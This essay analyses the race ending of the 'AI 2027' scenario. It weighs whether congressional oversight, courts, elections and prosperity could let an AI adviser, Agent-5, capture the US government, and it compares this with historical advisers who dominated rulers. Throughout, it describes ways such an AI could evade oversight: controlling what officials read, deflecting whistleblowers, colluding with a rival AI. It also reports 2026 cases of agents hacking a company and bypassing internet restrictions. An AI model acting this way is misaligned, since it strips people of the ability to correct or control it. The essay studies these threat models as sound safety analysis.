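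Even when someone raises the alarm, Congress has to decide whether to believe it. Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, points out that fire alarms are groups affected by an agency's decisions, so their complaints aren't necessarily credible. Commenting on another paper by Lupia and McCubbins, she gives three reasons why Congress might believe a group. The group may have made a sacrifice to make its point, it may have a reputation to lose, or Congress may know that the group shares its goals.

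The October whistleblower does well on the first of these standards. Leaking a secret memo can end someone's career, and few people would risk that for a claim they didn't believe. But taking such a risk shows only that someone is sincere, and OpenBrain's executives can say that sincere people are sometimes wrong without questioning anyone's motives.

Agent-5's later critics do worse. By 2029 they can post angry messages, but they risk nothing by posting them and hardly anyone reads them. Congress can also find reasons to doubt that other critics share its goals. Rival companies want OpenBrain's business, and the opposition party wants the President's job. Chinese and Russian propaganda bots have been stirring up hostility to AI for years, which makes even true warnings less convincing when they repeat them.

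Bawn also notes that Congress knows interest groups usually hold more extreme views than it does. Legislators can still learn from such a group if they allow for its bias, for instance by paying attention when an environmental group unexpectedly approves of a power station. By this logic, OpenBrain's worried researchers should be especially convincing, because people who have spent their careers building AI have little reason to exaggerate its dangers. But their opponents can dismiss the warnings without calling them liars, because the evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial.

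The critics' poor reputation hurts them most. People remember earlier warnings about AI-enabled bioweapons, massive disinformation and stock market crashes. None of these disasters happened, so people dismiss the warnings about Agent-5 too.

This is partly reasonable. Suppose an official thinks the critics are equally likely to be good judges of danger, whose predicted disasters happen half the time, or alarmists, whose predictions come true 5% of the time. Three predicted disasters then fail to happen. Good judges would be wrong three times in a row 12.5% of the time, and alarmists about 86%. The official should now be about 13% confident that the critics are good judges, and should give their next warning an 11% chance of being right, down from about 28%.

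But an 11% chance that an AI system is quietly taking over the government would be an excellent reason to hold a hearing. The failed predictions justify giving the critics less weight, but not ignoring them, as officials in the race ending do. Those predictions were also about different dangers, and some of the people who made them may not be the ones warning about Agent-5. A prediction can also fail because people took it seriously and prevented the disaster.

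Even a believable alarm needs someone in Congress to act on it. Hall and Miler (2008) point out that rules and procedures reduce the need for individual legislators to step in, but sometimes don't work unless one does. In the race ending, the legislators with the most power to step in are also the ones with access to Agent-5. A committee chair could ask it whether a complaint deserves a hearing and get a polite, well-argued summary of the complaint's weaknesses.

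A hearing would take weeks of her time and annoy the President, and its benefits would go to the whole country. Even if she isn't corrupt, she might easily leave the job to someone else, especially if the adviser who had been right about everything else told her there was nothing to find.

### What institutions did after AI incidents in 2026

AI's critics gained credibility in 2026, when real systems began to do some of the things they had warned about. In July, agents whose hacking skills OpenAI was testing broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. This makes the story less plausible where it has every warning fail. Agent-5 would be far more careful than those agents, but its critics would be harder to ridicule if its less careful predecessors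 had already caused a few scandals.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Within about two months of the vote in the race ending, humans probably lose their last chance to keep control, so what institutions achieved in a similar time is a useful comparison.

OpenAI itself acted first. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) says it paused for two weeks the training meant to prepare its latest models for release, and held back its largest planned run of a similar kind until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in training got past internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the company then said it would pause all other training and tool use for its most capable models. Later that month, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ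 reports* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

These decisions are probably the best evidence from 2026 against the race ending. OpenAI stopped more than once, even though this somewhat weakened its position in a close race. OpenBrain also sees warning signs and has a rival close behind, but it carries on at nearly full speed.

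The comparison is limited because OpenAI's agents had attacked a real company, while the evidence against Agent-4 was a set of odd test results that had innocent explanations. OpenAI also decided for itself when to stop and start again. The September incident came about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run, which suggests its new safeguards had missed something, as OpenBrain's quick fixes do.

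AI 2027 may overstate how quickly Congress acts. In the story, Congress issues subpoenas in the same month as the leak. Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in early September. That was seven or eight weeks after Hugging Face announced the breach.

On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, confirmed an inquiry into the whole AI industry. Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. At least one agency was therefore already looking for problems, whereas no regulator seems to be doing so in the race ending. But the inquiry was still under way at the end of September, so it would have been too slow to stop Agent-5 by itself.

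State governments, which the race ending doesn't mention, can act without the President. New York's RAISE Act will apply to the most advanced AI models from January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), and Illinois has an audit law, SB 315. Audits, like other police-patrol oversight, will work only as long as the auditors can understand what they find. Still, state laws would give Agent-5 more governments to win over, and it would need to know what people wanted in Albany and Springfield as well as in Washington.

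People inside the industry have also raised alarms in letters and in person. KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) describes a hearing on 5 October where witnesses from AI companies and people who had recently left them testified about the risks. OpenBrain's worried researchers could have done the same after losing the vote.

The federal government's main response fits the scenario well. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on superintelligence that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. However, NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that it is voluntary and unenforceable in court. Like the announcement of the Oversight Committee, the accord lets the government tell worried people that someone is in charge. On the same day, Trump promised never to "stifle"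 AI, which sounds much like the President in the story, who won't stop while he is winning.

Competition also affected the companies' promises. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped this pledge in February and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In AI 2027, the majority on the Oversight Committee reasons almost the same way about DeepCent. Even so, Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks in the summer.

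Within two and a half months of the Hugging Face announcement, a company had stopped some of its own work, a senator and the FTC were investigating, and the President had signed an unenforceable agreement. If the company had wanted to continue, as OpenBrain does, none of the public responses would have stopped it in that time.

### Whether a suspicious Congress would fall silent in two months

Congress is slow, but it is hard to silence. It has 535 members from two hostile parties, and the opposition gains votes by embarrassing the President. In October 2027 many members say that stopping AI is their top priority, and Congress has subpoenaed the people who know most about Agent-4. It is hard to believe that members would lose interest by Christmas because their leaders found Agent-5 very helpful.

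Research on Congress supports this objection. Selin (2023) finds in *Keeping tabs on the executive* that Congress oversees the executive branch much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. Feinstein argues in *Congress in the Administrative State* that this oversight significantly affects what agencies do, even though Congress is poorly designed for it. An angry letter from the relevant subcommittee can make an official hesitate, even if Congress passes no new law.

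Courts are an even bigger gap in the story. One judge can sometimes halt a project within days, while a majority in Congress takes months to assemble. Displaced workers, rival companies, state governments and people who live near a new robot factory would have reasons to sue. Agent-5 can't make them all its users at once, and some would sue just to get more money.

Slow institutions can also be a problem for Agent-5 because it needs their permission. In 2028 it builds factories in special economic zones where the government has waived the usual rules. *AI 2027* doesn't explain who waives them. Congress wrote many of these rules into law, so a president would have trouble setting them aside alone, and would also need Congress to fund new weapons. Even in the race ending, new medicines move "excruciatingly" slowly through approval at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It would be odd if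 Agent-5 could speed factories and weapons through every other agency but couldn't do the same for medicines at the FDA.

Agent-5 arguably doesn't have to silence Congress, because it needs the support of only the President, the Oversight Committee and a few congressional leaders. As early as February 2027, OpenBrain thinks the executive branch is basically the only body that can stop the company. The Committee exists because the White House expanded a contract, so its authority doesn't depend on a new law.

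The President could also veto any bill to shut Agent-5 down, and Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override him. Thirty-four of the 100 senators could therefore keep Agent-5 running, even if the other 66 held furious hearings throughout 2028.

Agent-5 also works much faster than any committee that might question it. In the first half of 2028 it thinks at about 200 times human speed, so if a committee gave OpenBrain 60 days to answer a subpoena, Agent-5 would have the equivalent of about 33 years to prepare. It could answer every question truthfully and still leave the committee with millions of pages to read.

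Lawsuits can take even longer. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early March 2026, and more than six months later the company's legal challenge had failed. A lawsuit that began in December 2027 and took as long would end in mid-2028, when officials already accept almost everything Agent-5 recommends. A judge could order a halt sooner, but the government would argue that stopping Agent-5 would endanger national security, and many judges would hesitate to overrule the President on that.

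This reply is convincing for the first few months, when Agent-5 mainly needs the government to leave it alone. It is less convincing later in 2028, when Agent-5 needs land, permits and money, because its opponents then only have to cause delays. Agent-5 would be excellent at fighting lawsuits and finding ways around the rules, but it couldn't make courts hear cases 200 times faster. If lawsuits held up its factories for a year, it would still depend on officials' goodwill in January 2029, when the winner of the election took office.

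## How prosperity protects Agent-5 from political opposition

Even if the courts delayed Agent-5's factories, a candidate who promised to shut it down would still have to win the 2028 election. In the race ending, the candidate would be asking voters to give up the best economy they had ever known.

### From an unpopular company to a luxurious basic income

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's net approval (approval minus disapproval) is −35% in July 2027. Most people see AI as a plot by big technology companies to take their jobs. In August, net approval falls towards −40%, although the stock market is booming and the White House offers job training and unemployment insurance.

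By the end of December 2027, GDP is "ballooning", politics is friendlier and every phone has impressive new apps. In mid-2028, tax revenues are growing as fast as the economy. Agent-5 manages the job losses so well that people are "happy to be replaced", and the politicians it advises are unusually generous to those who have lost out. Many displaced workers move to the special economic zones, which offer them enormous salaries and shares in the new companies.

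By 2029, poverty has ended, most diseases have cures and the Dow Jones has passed one million. People without real work collect an "incredibly luxurious" universal basic income. Most of those who are still scared or unhappy choose extraordinary new entertainment over posting angry messages.

The change in public mood in late 2027 is the hardest part to believe. A booming stock market does not make OpenBrain more popular in August, and the October leak causes a massive backlash. Two months later the country is full of optimism, although the public cannot yet use Agent-5.

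Public opinion recovers more slowly in the slowdown ending. In March 2028, OpenBrain's net approval is still about −20%, and most voters want AI development to stop. Americans become optimistic in July, when the government makes peace with China. By September the Vice President, who was trailing badly in March, leads by five points. *AI 2027* attributes this to the treaty, a slower arms build-up and greater openness. It does not describe people as happy to be replaced until October. Peace therefore seems to do more than prosperity to win over the public in that ending. In the race ending, by contrast, the President has just refused a pause that most Americans wanted.

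### How much voters reward growth

Retrospective voting is political scientists' term for judging a government by its results. A voter who is better off than four years ago may reward the party in power without knowing what caused the improvement. American voters seem to have judged presidents on the economy since George Washington's time. *Voting and the Macroeconomy*, a review of this research, describes Kramer's finding that the president's party won more votes when real income per person had grown.

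The economist Ray Fair has used an equation based on this idea to forecast presidential elections since 1980. According to PollyVote's *Fair's presidential vote equation*, each extra percentage point of growth per person in the first three quarters of an election year adds 0.673 points to the governing party's share of the two-party vote. Each extra point of inflation over the 15 quarters before the election lowers that share by 0.721 points. The party also gains 0.792 points for each of those 15 quarters in which growth per person was above an annual rate of 3.2%.

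Suppose that the boom begins in the last quarter of 2027 and that prices also rise quickly. Compared with an economy that had 2% growth and 2% inflation throughout, the equation gives:

| Change | Effect on the governing party's vote share |
|---|---|
| 10% growth in the first three quarters of 2028 | +5.4 points |
| Four quarters of strong growth | +3.2 points |
| 10% inflation in those four quarters | −1.5 points |

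The party would gain about 7 points, more than twice the equation's typical error of about 3. Growth this fast is rare, so the figure is rough, but a gain that large would decide almost any modern presidential election.

By the same calculation, if a president shut Agent-5 down in early 2028 and turned 10% growth into a 5% contraction, his party could expect to lose about 10 points. An official who had started to suspect Agent-5 would therefore have a strong reason to wait until after the election before trying to shut it down.

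However, growth doesn't always save a government. Fair explains in *Vote Equations* that good growth helped the Democrats in 2024 but high inflation hurt them about as much. His final forecast gave them 49.5% of the two-party vote, and they got 49.3%. He thinks they would probably have won if inflation had been much lower.

Two years later, prices hurt the Republicans. CBS News' *exit polls show how Democrats won in the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) reports that the economic issues that had helped Donald Trump win in 2024 now worked against his party. News India Times' *Voters punish Trump with historic swing to Democrats; Ramaswamy defeated in Ohio* reports that Democrats led by 12 points among voters who cared most about the economy and jobs, whereas Trump had led by 20 in 2024. Only 12% of voters said their family was getting ahead.

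Trump had promised every adult $5,000 if Republicans kept Congress. Hindustan Times' *Five takeaways from democrats' stunning midterm blowout* (2026) reports that voters didn't believe him. They were also angry about other things, including the war in Iran, so the midterm result doesn't show how they would react to money they actually received.

Agent-5 could have a similar problem with prices in 2028. It uses most of its new manufacturing capacity to build still more capacity, and some of the rest to make weapons. New robot factories count towards GDP, but most of them don't make goods for households. Early on, the robot economy also depends on supplies from the human economy, so it would compete with households for electricity, metals and land. GDP could soar while food and rent became more expensive. Generous payments to displaced workers would push prices up further if there was nothing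 extra to buy.

Agent-5 could avoid this by making more consumer goods, though it would then have to build its factories more slowly. It would probably accept the delay, since it cares more about certainty than speed. But *AI 2027* has Agent-5 producing a million robots a month by the end of 2028 while keeping nearly everyone happy, and doesn't explain how both could happen so quickly.

### Whether money makes up for a lost job

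Even a generous payment may not make people happy to be replaced. In a 1998 study of West German men, the economists Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann found that unemployment made the men much less satisfied with their lives. Lost income accounted for a much smaller part of this drop than the other effects of being out of work. If the same is true in 2028, replacing people's salaries would prevent only that smaller part.

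People may suffer less from being out of work when nobody expects them to work. In 2014, Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb reported that long-term unemployed Germans became more satisfied with their lives when they retired, although they still had no job. Someone who lost her job in 2029, when almost nobody's work was needed, might feel more like a pensioner than an unemployed person. But someone who lost her job in early 2028 would see most of her neighbours still working, so job loss would probably hurt most during the months when Agent-5 still needed public support.

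The new jobs in the special economic zones would help some people. But Agent-5 uses phones and augmented-reality glasses to tell the workers how to do every detail of the construction, so an experienced engineer might take the salary and still resent the job.

Americans also disliked AI before it had taken many jobs. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half said they were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. Some of that concern was visible in the 2026 elections. Mint's *US midterm election results* reports that Ohio's Republican senator, Jon Husted, lost after struggling to overcome voters' anger about datacentres, though a negative advertisement by his party's candidate for governor also hurt him. In Texas, governor-elect Gina Hinojosa called for a pause on new datacentres until the state had stronger rules.

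These voters hadn't received a luxurious basic income or a cure for a relative's cancer, and either could change a lot of minds. But dislike of AI seems too strong for a few months of growth and some excellent apps to overcome.

Agent-5 can be safe from public opposition even if people are unhappy, though. A man who is miserable without his job, but can pay his rent and has plenty of entertainment at home, may never go to a protest. *AI 2027* would be more believable if it claimed that most people in 2028 were too comfortable to resist, not that they were glad to be replaced.

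### When a government no longer needs its citizens' taxes

A rentier state gets most of its income from a resource such as oil rather than from taxes on its people's work. A government that depends on taxing workers has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and employed. It also has to worry about what they will do if it ignores them.

Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from workers, and half of them stop paying in protest. It loses 40% of its revenue and will probably have to negotiate. If AI companies pay 90% of its revenue and workers pay 10%, the same protest costs it 5%.

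The political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He found some support for two explanations, that low taxes and generous spending reduce the pressure for democracy and that oil money pays for repression. His conclusions remain disputed. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period and found no sign that relying on natural resources made them more authoritarian.

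Brazil offers a cleaner test because federal funding for its municipalities increases at certain population thresholds, so a town just above one gets more money than an almost identical town just below it. Fernanda Brollo and colleagues compared such towns in a 2013 study. They found that extra money led to more corruption and less educated candidates for mayor, but also made sitting mayors more likely to be re-elected. Money can therefore protect politicians who govern badly, though this evidence doesn't show that it would make a whole country less democratic.

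Several writers expect AI to have a similar effect. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that states need citizens to provide tax revenue, staff the security forces and run the legal system, and that AI could replace them in all three roles. *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, warns that once powerful people get their income from AI, they will lose their reason to invest in everyone else's education, jobs and welfare. *AI 2027* cites this argument in its slowdown ending when it compares America in 2029 to a poor country on top of giant oil fields.

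The security forces may matter more than the taxes in the race ending. A president who orders soldiers to fire on protesters has to worry that the soldiers will refuse. After the generals take humans out of the loop in 2028, fewer people can refuse.

*Position* (2026) argues that governments should enact a "token tax" on AI use before they lose their incentive to care for citizens. The tax could pay for a basic income, but it would make the state more dependent on AI companies. The paper also claims that most people in oil states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about the Gulf states, whose governments have spent heavily on their citizens while allowing them little political power.

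The Gulf is therefore the better comparison for *AI 2027*, where politicians become more generous as they need people less. Generosity also becomes cheaper as the economy grows. Paying $100,000 a year to each of America's roughly 260 million adults would cost $26 trillion, close to the country's entire output in 2025. In an economy ten times as large, it would cost less than 9% of output. Agent-5 could easily recommend such payments if they kept people quiet.

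The comparison with oil has limits. One reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objects that its examples of good and bad resource management, Norway and the Congo, differ in too many ways to show that institutions explain why one managed its resources better. He also finds it implausible that AI would become able to do every job and then stop improving before it became dangerous.

*AI 2027* avoids that second objection because its AI systems keep improving until they kill nearly everyone in mid-2030. But governments then have only about two years after the mass job losses to stop answering to their citizens. Politicians in 2028 still have an election to win, so they have reason to care about voters who pay no tax. The rentier state therefore describes where America is heading better than it explains why Agent-5 meets so little opposition in 2028.

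Oil-rich governments can ignore their citizens, but they still decide how to spend the money. In the race ending, by contrast, Agent-5 produces much of the new wealth and also advises the politicians who distribute it.

### Whether prosperity comes too late to cause the capture

*AI 2027* puts humanity's last plausible chance to keep control in December 2027. By then GDP is growing fast and good new software is plentiful, but OpenBrain hasn't yet released Agent-5 to the public or built the special economic zones. The basic income and most of the cures come even later. Most of this prosperity arrives after the Oversight Committee gives Agent-5 more autonomy in November, so it can't explain that decision.

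The *promise* of wealth has some influence earlier. In February 2027, the President's advisers tell him that nationalising OpenBrain would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". In November, the promise of wealth also helps Agent-5 win over the Committee, though the Committee would probably have given Agent-5 more freedom just to beat China.

Prosperity helps explain why December was the last chance. For much of 2028, Agent-5 is safe largely because nobody with the power to switch it off wants to. If prices and unemployment had soared while OpenBrain's net approval stayed at −35%, some of the people with that power would probably have changed their minds, especially with an election coming. Humanity's last chance might then have come in the autumn of 2028.

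Officials in a recession would still rely on Agent-5, and would probably ask it how to end the recession. But candidates could win votes by promising to get rid of Agent-5, and some of them might intend to keep that promise.

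## Historical advisers who gained control over rulers

Many rulers have depended on an adviser they had every legal right to dismiss. A president who wanted to get rid of Agent-5 in 2028 would be in the same position. The eight cases below, from China in 210 BC to South Korea in 2016, offer evidence that experiments can't, because these rulers stood to lose power and sometimes their lives, and most of them kept the same adviser for years.

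### Sejanus and Zhao Gao

Lucius Aelius Sejanus ran the headquarters of the Roman emperor Tiberius. He got the position through his father, who was already prefect of the Praetorian Guard. Tiberius made Sejanus joint prefect with his father in AD 14, and Sejanus soon held the post alone.

In *Seianus Augustus*, Champlin (2012) asks how Tiberius, who was intelligent and deeply suspicious, could fall under Sejanus's influence. Part of his answer is that Sejanus worked hard to look like the perfect servant. Tacitus hated Sejanus and Velleius praised him, but both describe the same public image of constant work and vigilance.

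In AD 26, rocks fell on a dinner party in a seaside cave, and soldiers found Sejanus on his hands and knees, shielding Tiberius with his body. Tiberius trusted him completely from then on. Because the rocks could have killed Sejanus, the rescue was much better evidence of loyalty than a week of uneventful service. But Sejanus still held no official power of his own and would probably have lost everything if Tiberius had died, so he had a reason to save Tiberius even if he was disloyal.

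Tiberius then settled on the island of Capri, and Sejanus became the main channel between him and Rome. By AD 28, people said that nobody could become consul without Sejanus's help. Senators waited for him in fields and on the shore, and flattered his doorkeepers.

On 18 October AD 31, the senate met to hear a letter from Tiberius that Sejanus expected to make him co-ruler. Tiberius had secretly given command of the Guard to another officer, Macro, who promised the guards a reward and sent them back to their camp. In the letter, Tiberius raised trivial matters and mild complaints before asking the senate to put Sejanus under guard. The senators condemned Sejanus that afternoon, and he died the same day.

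Zhao Gao was a legal expert who managed the carriages of China's First Emperor and taught law to his youngest son, Huhai. When the emperor died on a journey in 210 BC, Zhao Gao and the chancellor, Li Si, are said to have put Huhai on the throne by forging an order that made the emperor's eldest son kill himself. Huhai was about 20 and owed his position to his tutor.

Zhao Gao persuaded the emperor to stay deep inside the palace, where officials wouldn't notice his mistakes, and dealt with the officials himself. He had Li Si executed and took his place. In the best-known story about Zhao Gao, he brought a deer to court and called it a horse. The emperor laughed and asked the others what they saw. Some said it was a horse, and Zhao Gao later punished those who had said it was a deer. In 207 BC, with rebels closing in, he forced the emperor to kill himself. The next ruler had Zhao Gao killed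 almost at once.

Zhao Gao needed a public test to find out who would contradict him, so he called a deer a horse at court. Agent-5 can quietly learn the same thing from the questions officials ask it.

The main account of Zhao Gao was written about a century after the events, under the Han dynasty, which replaced the one he served. In a bamboo manuscript also from the Han, the First Emperor approves Huhai as heir, so that version involves no forgery. Scholars disagree about what kind of text the manuscript is. Yang (2024) reads it as a disguised warning to the first Han emperor, who was considering replacing his crown prince.

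### The Frankish mayors and the Fujiwara regents

The mayors of the palace managed the households of the Merovingian kings, who ruled the Franks in what is now France, Belgium and western Germany. After King Dagobert died in 639, several kings inherited the throne as children. The mayors handed out land and offices in the kings' names and led the royal armies.

In the 650s a mayor called Grimoald seems to have put his son on the throne, and his enemies killed him for it. His relatives waited nearly a century before they tried again. When the king died in 737, the mayor Charles Martel was secure enough not to appoint another. Charles's son Pippin later asked the pope whether it was right for the Franks to have kings without power. The pope is said to have replied that the man who had the power should also have the title. In 751 Pippin sent the last Merovingian to a monastery and became king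 himself. The annals that report this exchange come from Pippin's dynasty, which had good reason to make the old kings look useless.

The Fujiwara family controlled Japan's emperors for about two centuries without taking the throne. In 858 Fujiwara no Yoshifusa's eight-year-old grandson became emperor, and Yoshifusa governed for him. Later heads of the family repeatedly married their daughters to emperors, raised the resulting grandsons in Fujiwara houses, and governed as regents when the boys came to the throne. Emperors often retired young, which made room for another child. Three grandsons of Fujiwara no Michinaga, the most powerful of the regents, became emperor.

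The Fujiwara family's control depended on having grandsons who could become emperor, and eventually it had none to put on the throne. Go-Sanjō, who became emperor in 1068 at the age of 33, was the son of an imperial princess and had no Fujiwara grandfather to obey. Retired emperors soon held most of the regents' power. The family continued to provide regents until 1868, so for most of its history it held the office but had little real power.

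### Richelieu under a king who could say no

Cardinal Richelieu is the hardest of the eight to describe as capturing his ruler. The king's mother, Marie de Médicis, got him onto Louis XIII's council in 1624, when Louis was 22 and didn't trust him. Richelieu made himself hard to replace mainly by being very good at the work. He ran French diplomacy, directed the siege of La Rochelle that ended Protestant military power there, and filled the ministries with men who owed him their careers. He sent Louis long memoranda that set out the options, usually in a way that favored his own choice.

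In November 1630 Marie demanded that her son Louis dismiss Richelieu. Courtiers thought she had won and hurried to congratulate her, but the next day Louis decided to keep him, and Marie soon left France for good. Richelieu stayed in office until he died in 1642.

Many historians now think that Louis made the important decisions himself after listening to Richelieu, whose aims he shared. If so, the king relied on Richelieu for 18 years without losing control. To outsiders, it would have looked very much as if Richelieu controlled him, since Louis approved most of what Richelieu proposed.

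### Struensee, Rasputin and Choi Soon-sil

Johann Friedrich Struensee was a German doctor who joined Christian VII of Denmark on a tour of Europe in 1768. The king was mentally ill, and Struensee was unusually good at calming him. Struensee also became the queen's lover. He governed the country for about 16 months from September 1770 and issued more than 1,000 orders, including orders abolishing torture and censorship. From July 1771, his signature had the force of the king's.

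Struensee quickly made enemies as he issued new laws. Pamphleteers used their new freedom to attack him, and a few weeks before his arrest he disbanded the royal foot guards, who might have protected him. In January 1772, a group around the king's stepmother went to the king's bedroom after a masked ball and got him to sign orders for the arrests. Struensee was beheaded in April. The conspirators then ruled through the same sick king until 1784, when his 16-year-old son got him to sign another order and took over.

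Grigori Rasputin, a Siberian peasant with a reputation as a holy man, met Tsar Nicholas II and his wife Alexandra in 1905. Their only son had haemophilia, and his bleeding seemed to ease when Rasputin prayed for him or reassured the family. No doctor could do as much, so Alexandra refused to give Rasputin up despite police reports of his drinking. After Nicholas left to command the army in 1915, she passed on Rasputin's recommendations for ministers, and Nicholas appointed some of them.

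Historians still argue about how much influence Rasputin had. Tsar Nicholas II ignored much of his advice, including his warning against going to war in 1914. Aristocrats murdered Rasputin in December 1916, and the monarchy fell less than three months later.

Choi Soon-sil, who never held public office, edited South Korean president Park Geun-hye's speeches, saw confidential documents and used their friendship to extract money from big companies. Choi's father, who led a religious sect, had befriended Park after an assassin killed Park's mother in 1974, and Choi remained a close friend when Park became president in 2013.

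On 24 October 2016 the broadcaster JTBC reported that it had found drafts of Park's speeches on Choi's tablet. Parliament impeached Park 46 days later, the Constitutional Court unanimously removed her in March 2017, and Choi went to prison.

This case is a problem for *AI 2027*, because a free press, a parliament and angry crowds suspended a president in less than the roughly two months the scenario leaves between the October leak and humanity's last chance to keep control. But the evidence in that case included a speech with an outsider's corrections on it, which anyone could understand, and a journalist who obtained Agent-5's code would have no evidence that simple to show.

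### Which features recur

The coding below is rough, and a specialist could reasonably change several entries. The last row describes Agent-5 when senior officials first get access to it.

| Adviser | Exceptional competence | Personal charm | Control of access | Power over appointments | Command of force | Weak, young or ill ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sejanus | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
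| Zhao Gao | Partly | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mayors of the palace | Partly | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fujiwara regents | Partly | Unclear | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Richelieu | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Struensee | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rasputin | No | Yes | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Choi | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No |
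| *Agent-5, December 2027* | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |

The most common feature was power over appointments, which six of the eight advisers clearly had and the other two had to some degree. Five controlled access to the ruler. Four served rulers who were ill or very young, including some Merovingians and Japanese emperors who were small children. Only two were exceptionally competent, only two clearly had great personal charm, and only two clearly commanded force.

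Unusual persuasive skill was the main cause of control only in Rasputin's case, and his control was among the weakest. Struensee was charming and might count as a second case. But the conspirators who replaced him had much less charm and still ruled through the same king for 12 years, mostly by being present when the king signed documents.

Agent-5 starts out both exceptionally able and very charming, a combination that none of these advisers clearly had, but it doesn't clearly have any of the other features. The officials it advises are healthy adults who can talk to whomever they like. So these cases are some evidence that control doesn't require extraordinary persuasion, but they also suggest that the usual way of gaining it isn't available to Agent-5 in December 2027.

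By mid-2028 Agent-5 has substitutes for two of the missing features. A child emperor needed a regent because he couldn't tell a good decree from a bad one, and an intelligent Cabinet member is in much the same position when she reads Agent-5's proposals. Sejanus decided which messages reached Tiberius on Capri. Agent-5 can't stop an official from opening a newspaper, but it writes most of the summaries she reads and decides what she learns about its own loyalty. These weak rulers all understood much less than their advisers did. In the past this was mainly because the ruler was a child or ill, but officials understand less than Agent-5 because it is so much more capable than everyone else.

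### Why rulers chose less able advisers

Many rulers understood this danger. In *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin explain why a dictator who fears betrayal may deliberately appoint a mediocre vizier, or chief adviser. In a 2013 Moscow Times article, *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent*, one of them calls their account a "toy model", meaning it gives a rough idea of how something works and shouldn't be used for precise forecasts.

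In the model, an enemy of the ruler tries to win over the vizier. A vizier who joins a plot is rewarded if it succeeds and killed by the ruler if it fails. An able vizier is better at judging which enemies are strong enough to win.

As a simplified example, suppose that a vizier gains by betraying his ruler whenever a plot has more than a 50% chance of success, and that plots always fail without his help. With his help, three plots in ten are strong and have an 80% chance, while the rest have a 20% chance. A dull vizier can't tell them apart, so he gives every plot a 38% chance and stays loyal. An able vizier can, so he joins only the strong ones, and the ruler loses power in 24% of all plots.

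A dull vizier is safer for a ruler because he doesn't know when to betray his master, not because he is more honest. Weak and vulnerable rulers have the most to fear from a vizier who does know, so they are the most willing to give up competence for safety.

In *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, Zakharov (2016) gives a different reason why dictators prefer incompetent subordinates. If the dictator falls, a talented official may find work under the next ruler, so a mediocre one has more reason to protect the present ruler. By that reasoning, Agent-5 is a very bad choice of adviser, because whoever wins the 2028 election will want to use it too.

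Gehlbach's *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present* previews a model he is developing with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja, in which the adviser may try to seize power. Because of this risk, rulers tend to choose someone neither too incompetent nor too competent. Stalin's right-hand man, for example, was Molotov rather than the brilliant Trotsky. A very able ruler can rely on a very able adviser, as Kemal Atatürk did with İsmet İnönü in Turkey. A ruler who doubts that he could win a power struggle may do without a right-hand man, as Idi Amin did in Uganda.

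On this account, hiring Agent-5 in late 2027 isn't absurd, since humans would probably still win an open fight. But unlike İnönü after Atatürk appointed him, Agent-5 becomes far more capable once it has the job. Officials who judge that they can control Agent-5 when they hire it are also appointing the Agent-5 of summer 2028, which they couldn't control.

### Why officials buy the most capable adviser

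Unlike the fearful dictator, the officials in the race ending choose the most capable adviser available and give it more to do as it improves.

The main reason is that most officials think of Agent-5 as a product that OpenBrain trained to follow rules, and they expect a better version to follow them better. A dictator assumes that a clever vizier has ambitions of his own, but these officials don't think they are trading loyalty for competence.

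The outside threat pushes officials the same way. *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, which studies how dictators choose their armies, finds that rulers put competence first only in narrow circumstances. A competent army may survive a change of regime, so it has little reason to save the ruler unless the enemy is so radical that it would destroy the whole elite, including the officers. American officials see China as roughly this kind of threat. But China doesn't threaten Agent-5 in the same way, because Agent-5 can make a deal with China's AI system, and does so in 2028. The officials therefore accept the risk of a very capable protector without the shared danger that would keep it loyal.

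A king who feared a first-rate minister could hire a second-rate one for the same pay or perhaps less. According to a note in *AI 2027*, however, Agent-5 is cheaper and faster to run than Agent-3 or Agent-4, and it is hard to justify paying more for a dumber system.

A sultan who picked the wrong vizier might be killed, so he thought hard about loyalty, whereas a single Cabinet member who uses Agent-5 adds only slightly to a danger that everyone shares. In a later model by Egorov and Sonin, dictators care more about loyalty, relative to competence, when they have more to lose. The officials do have everything to lose, but they think the threat comes from China rather than Agent-5.

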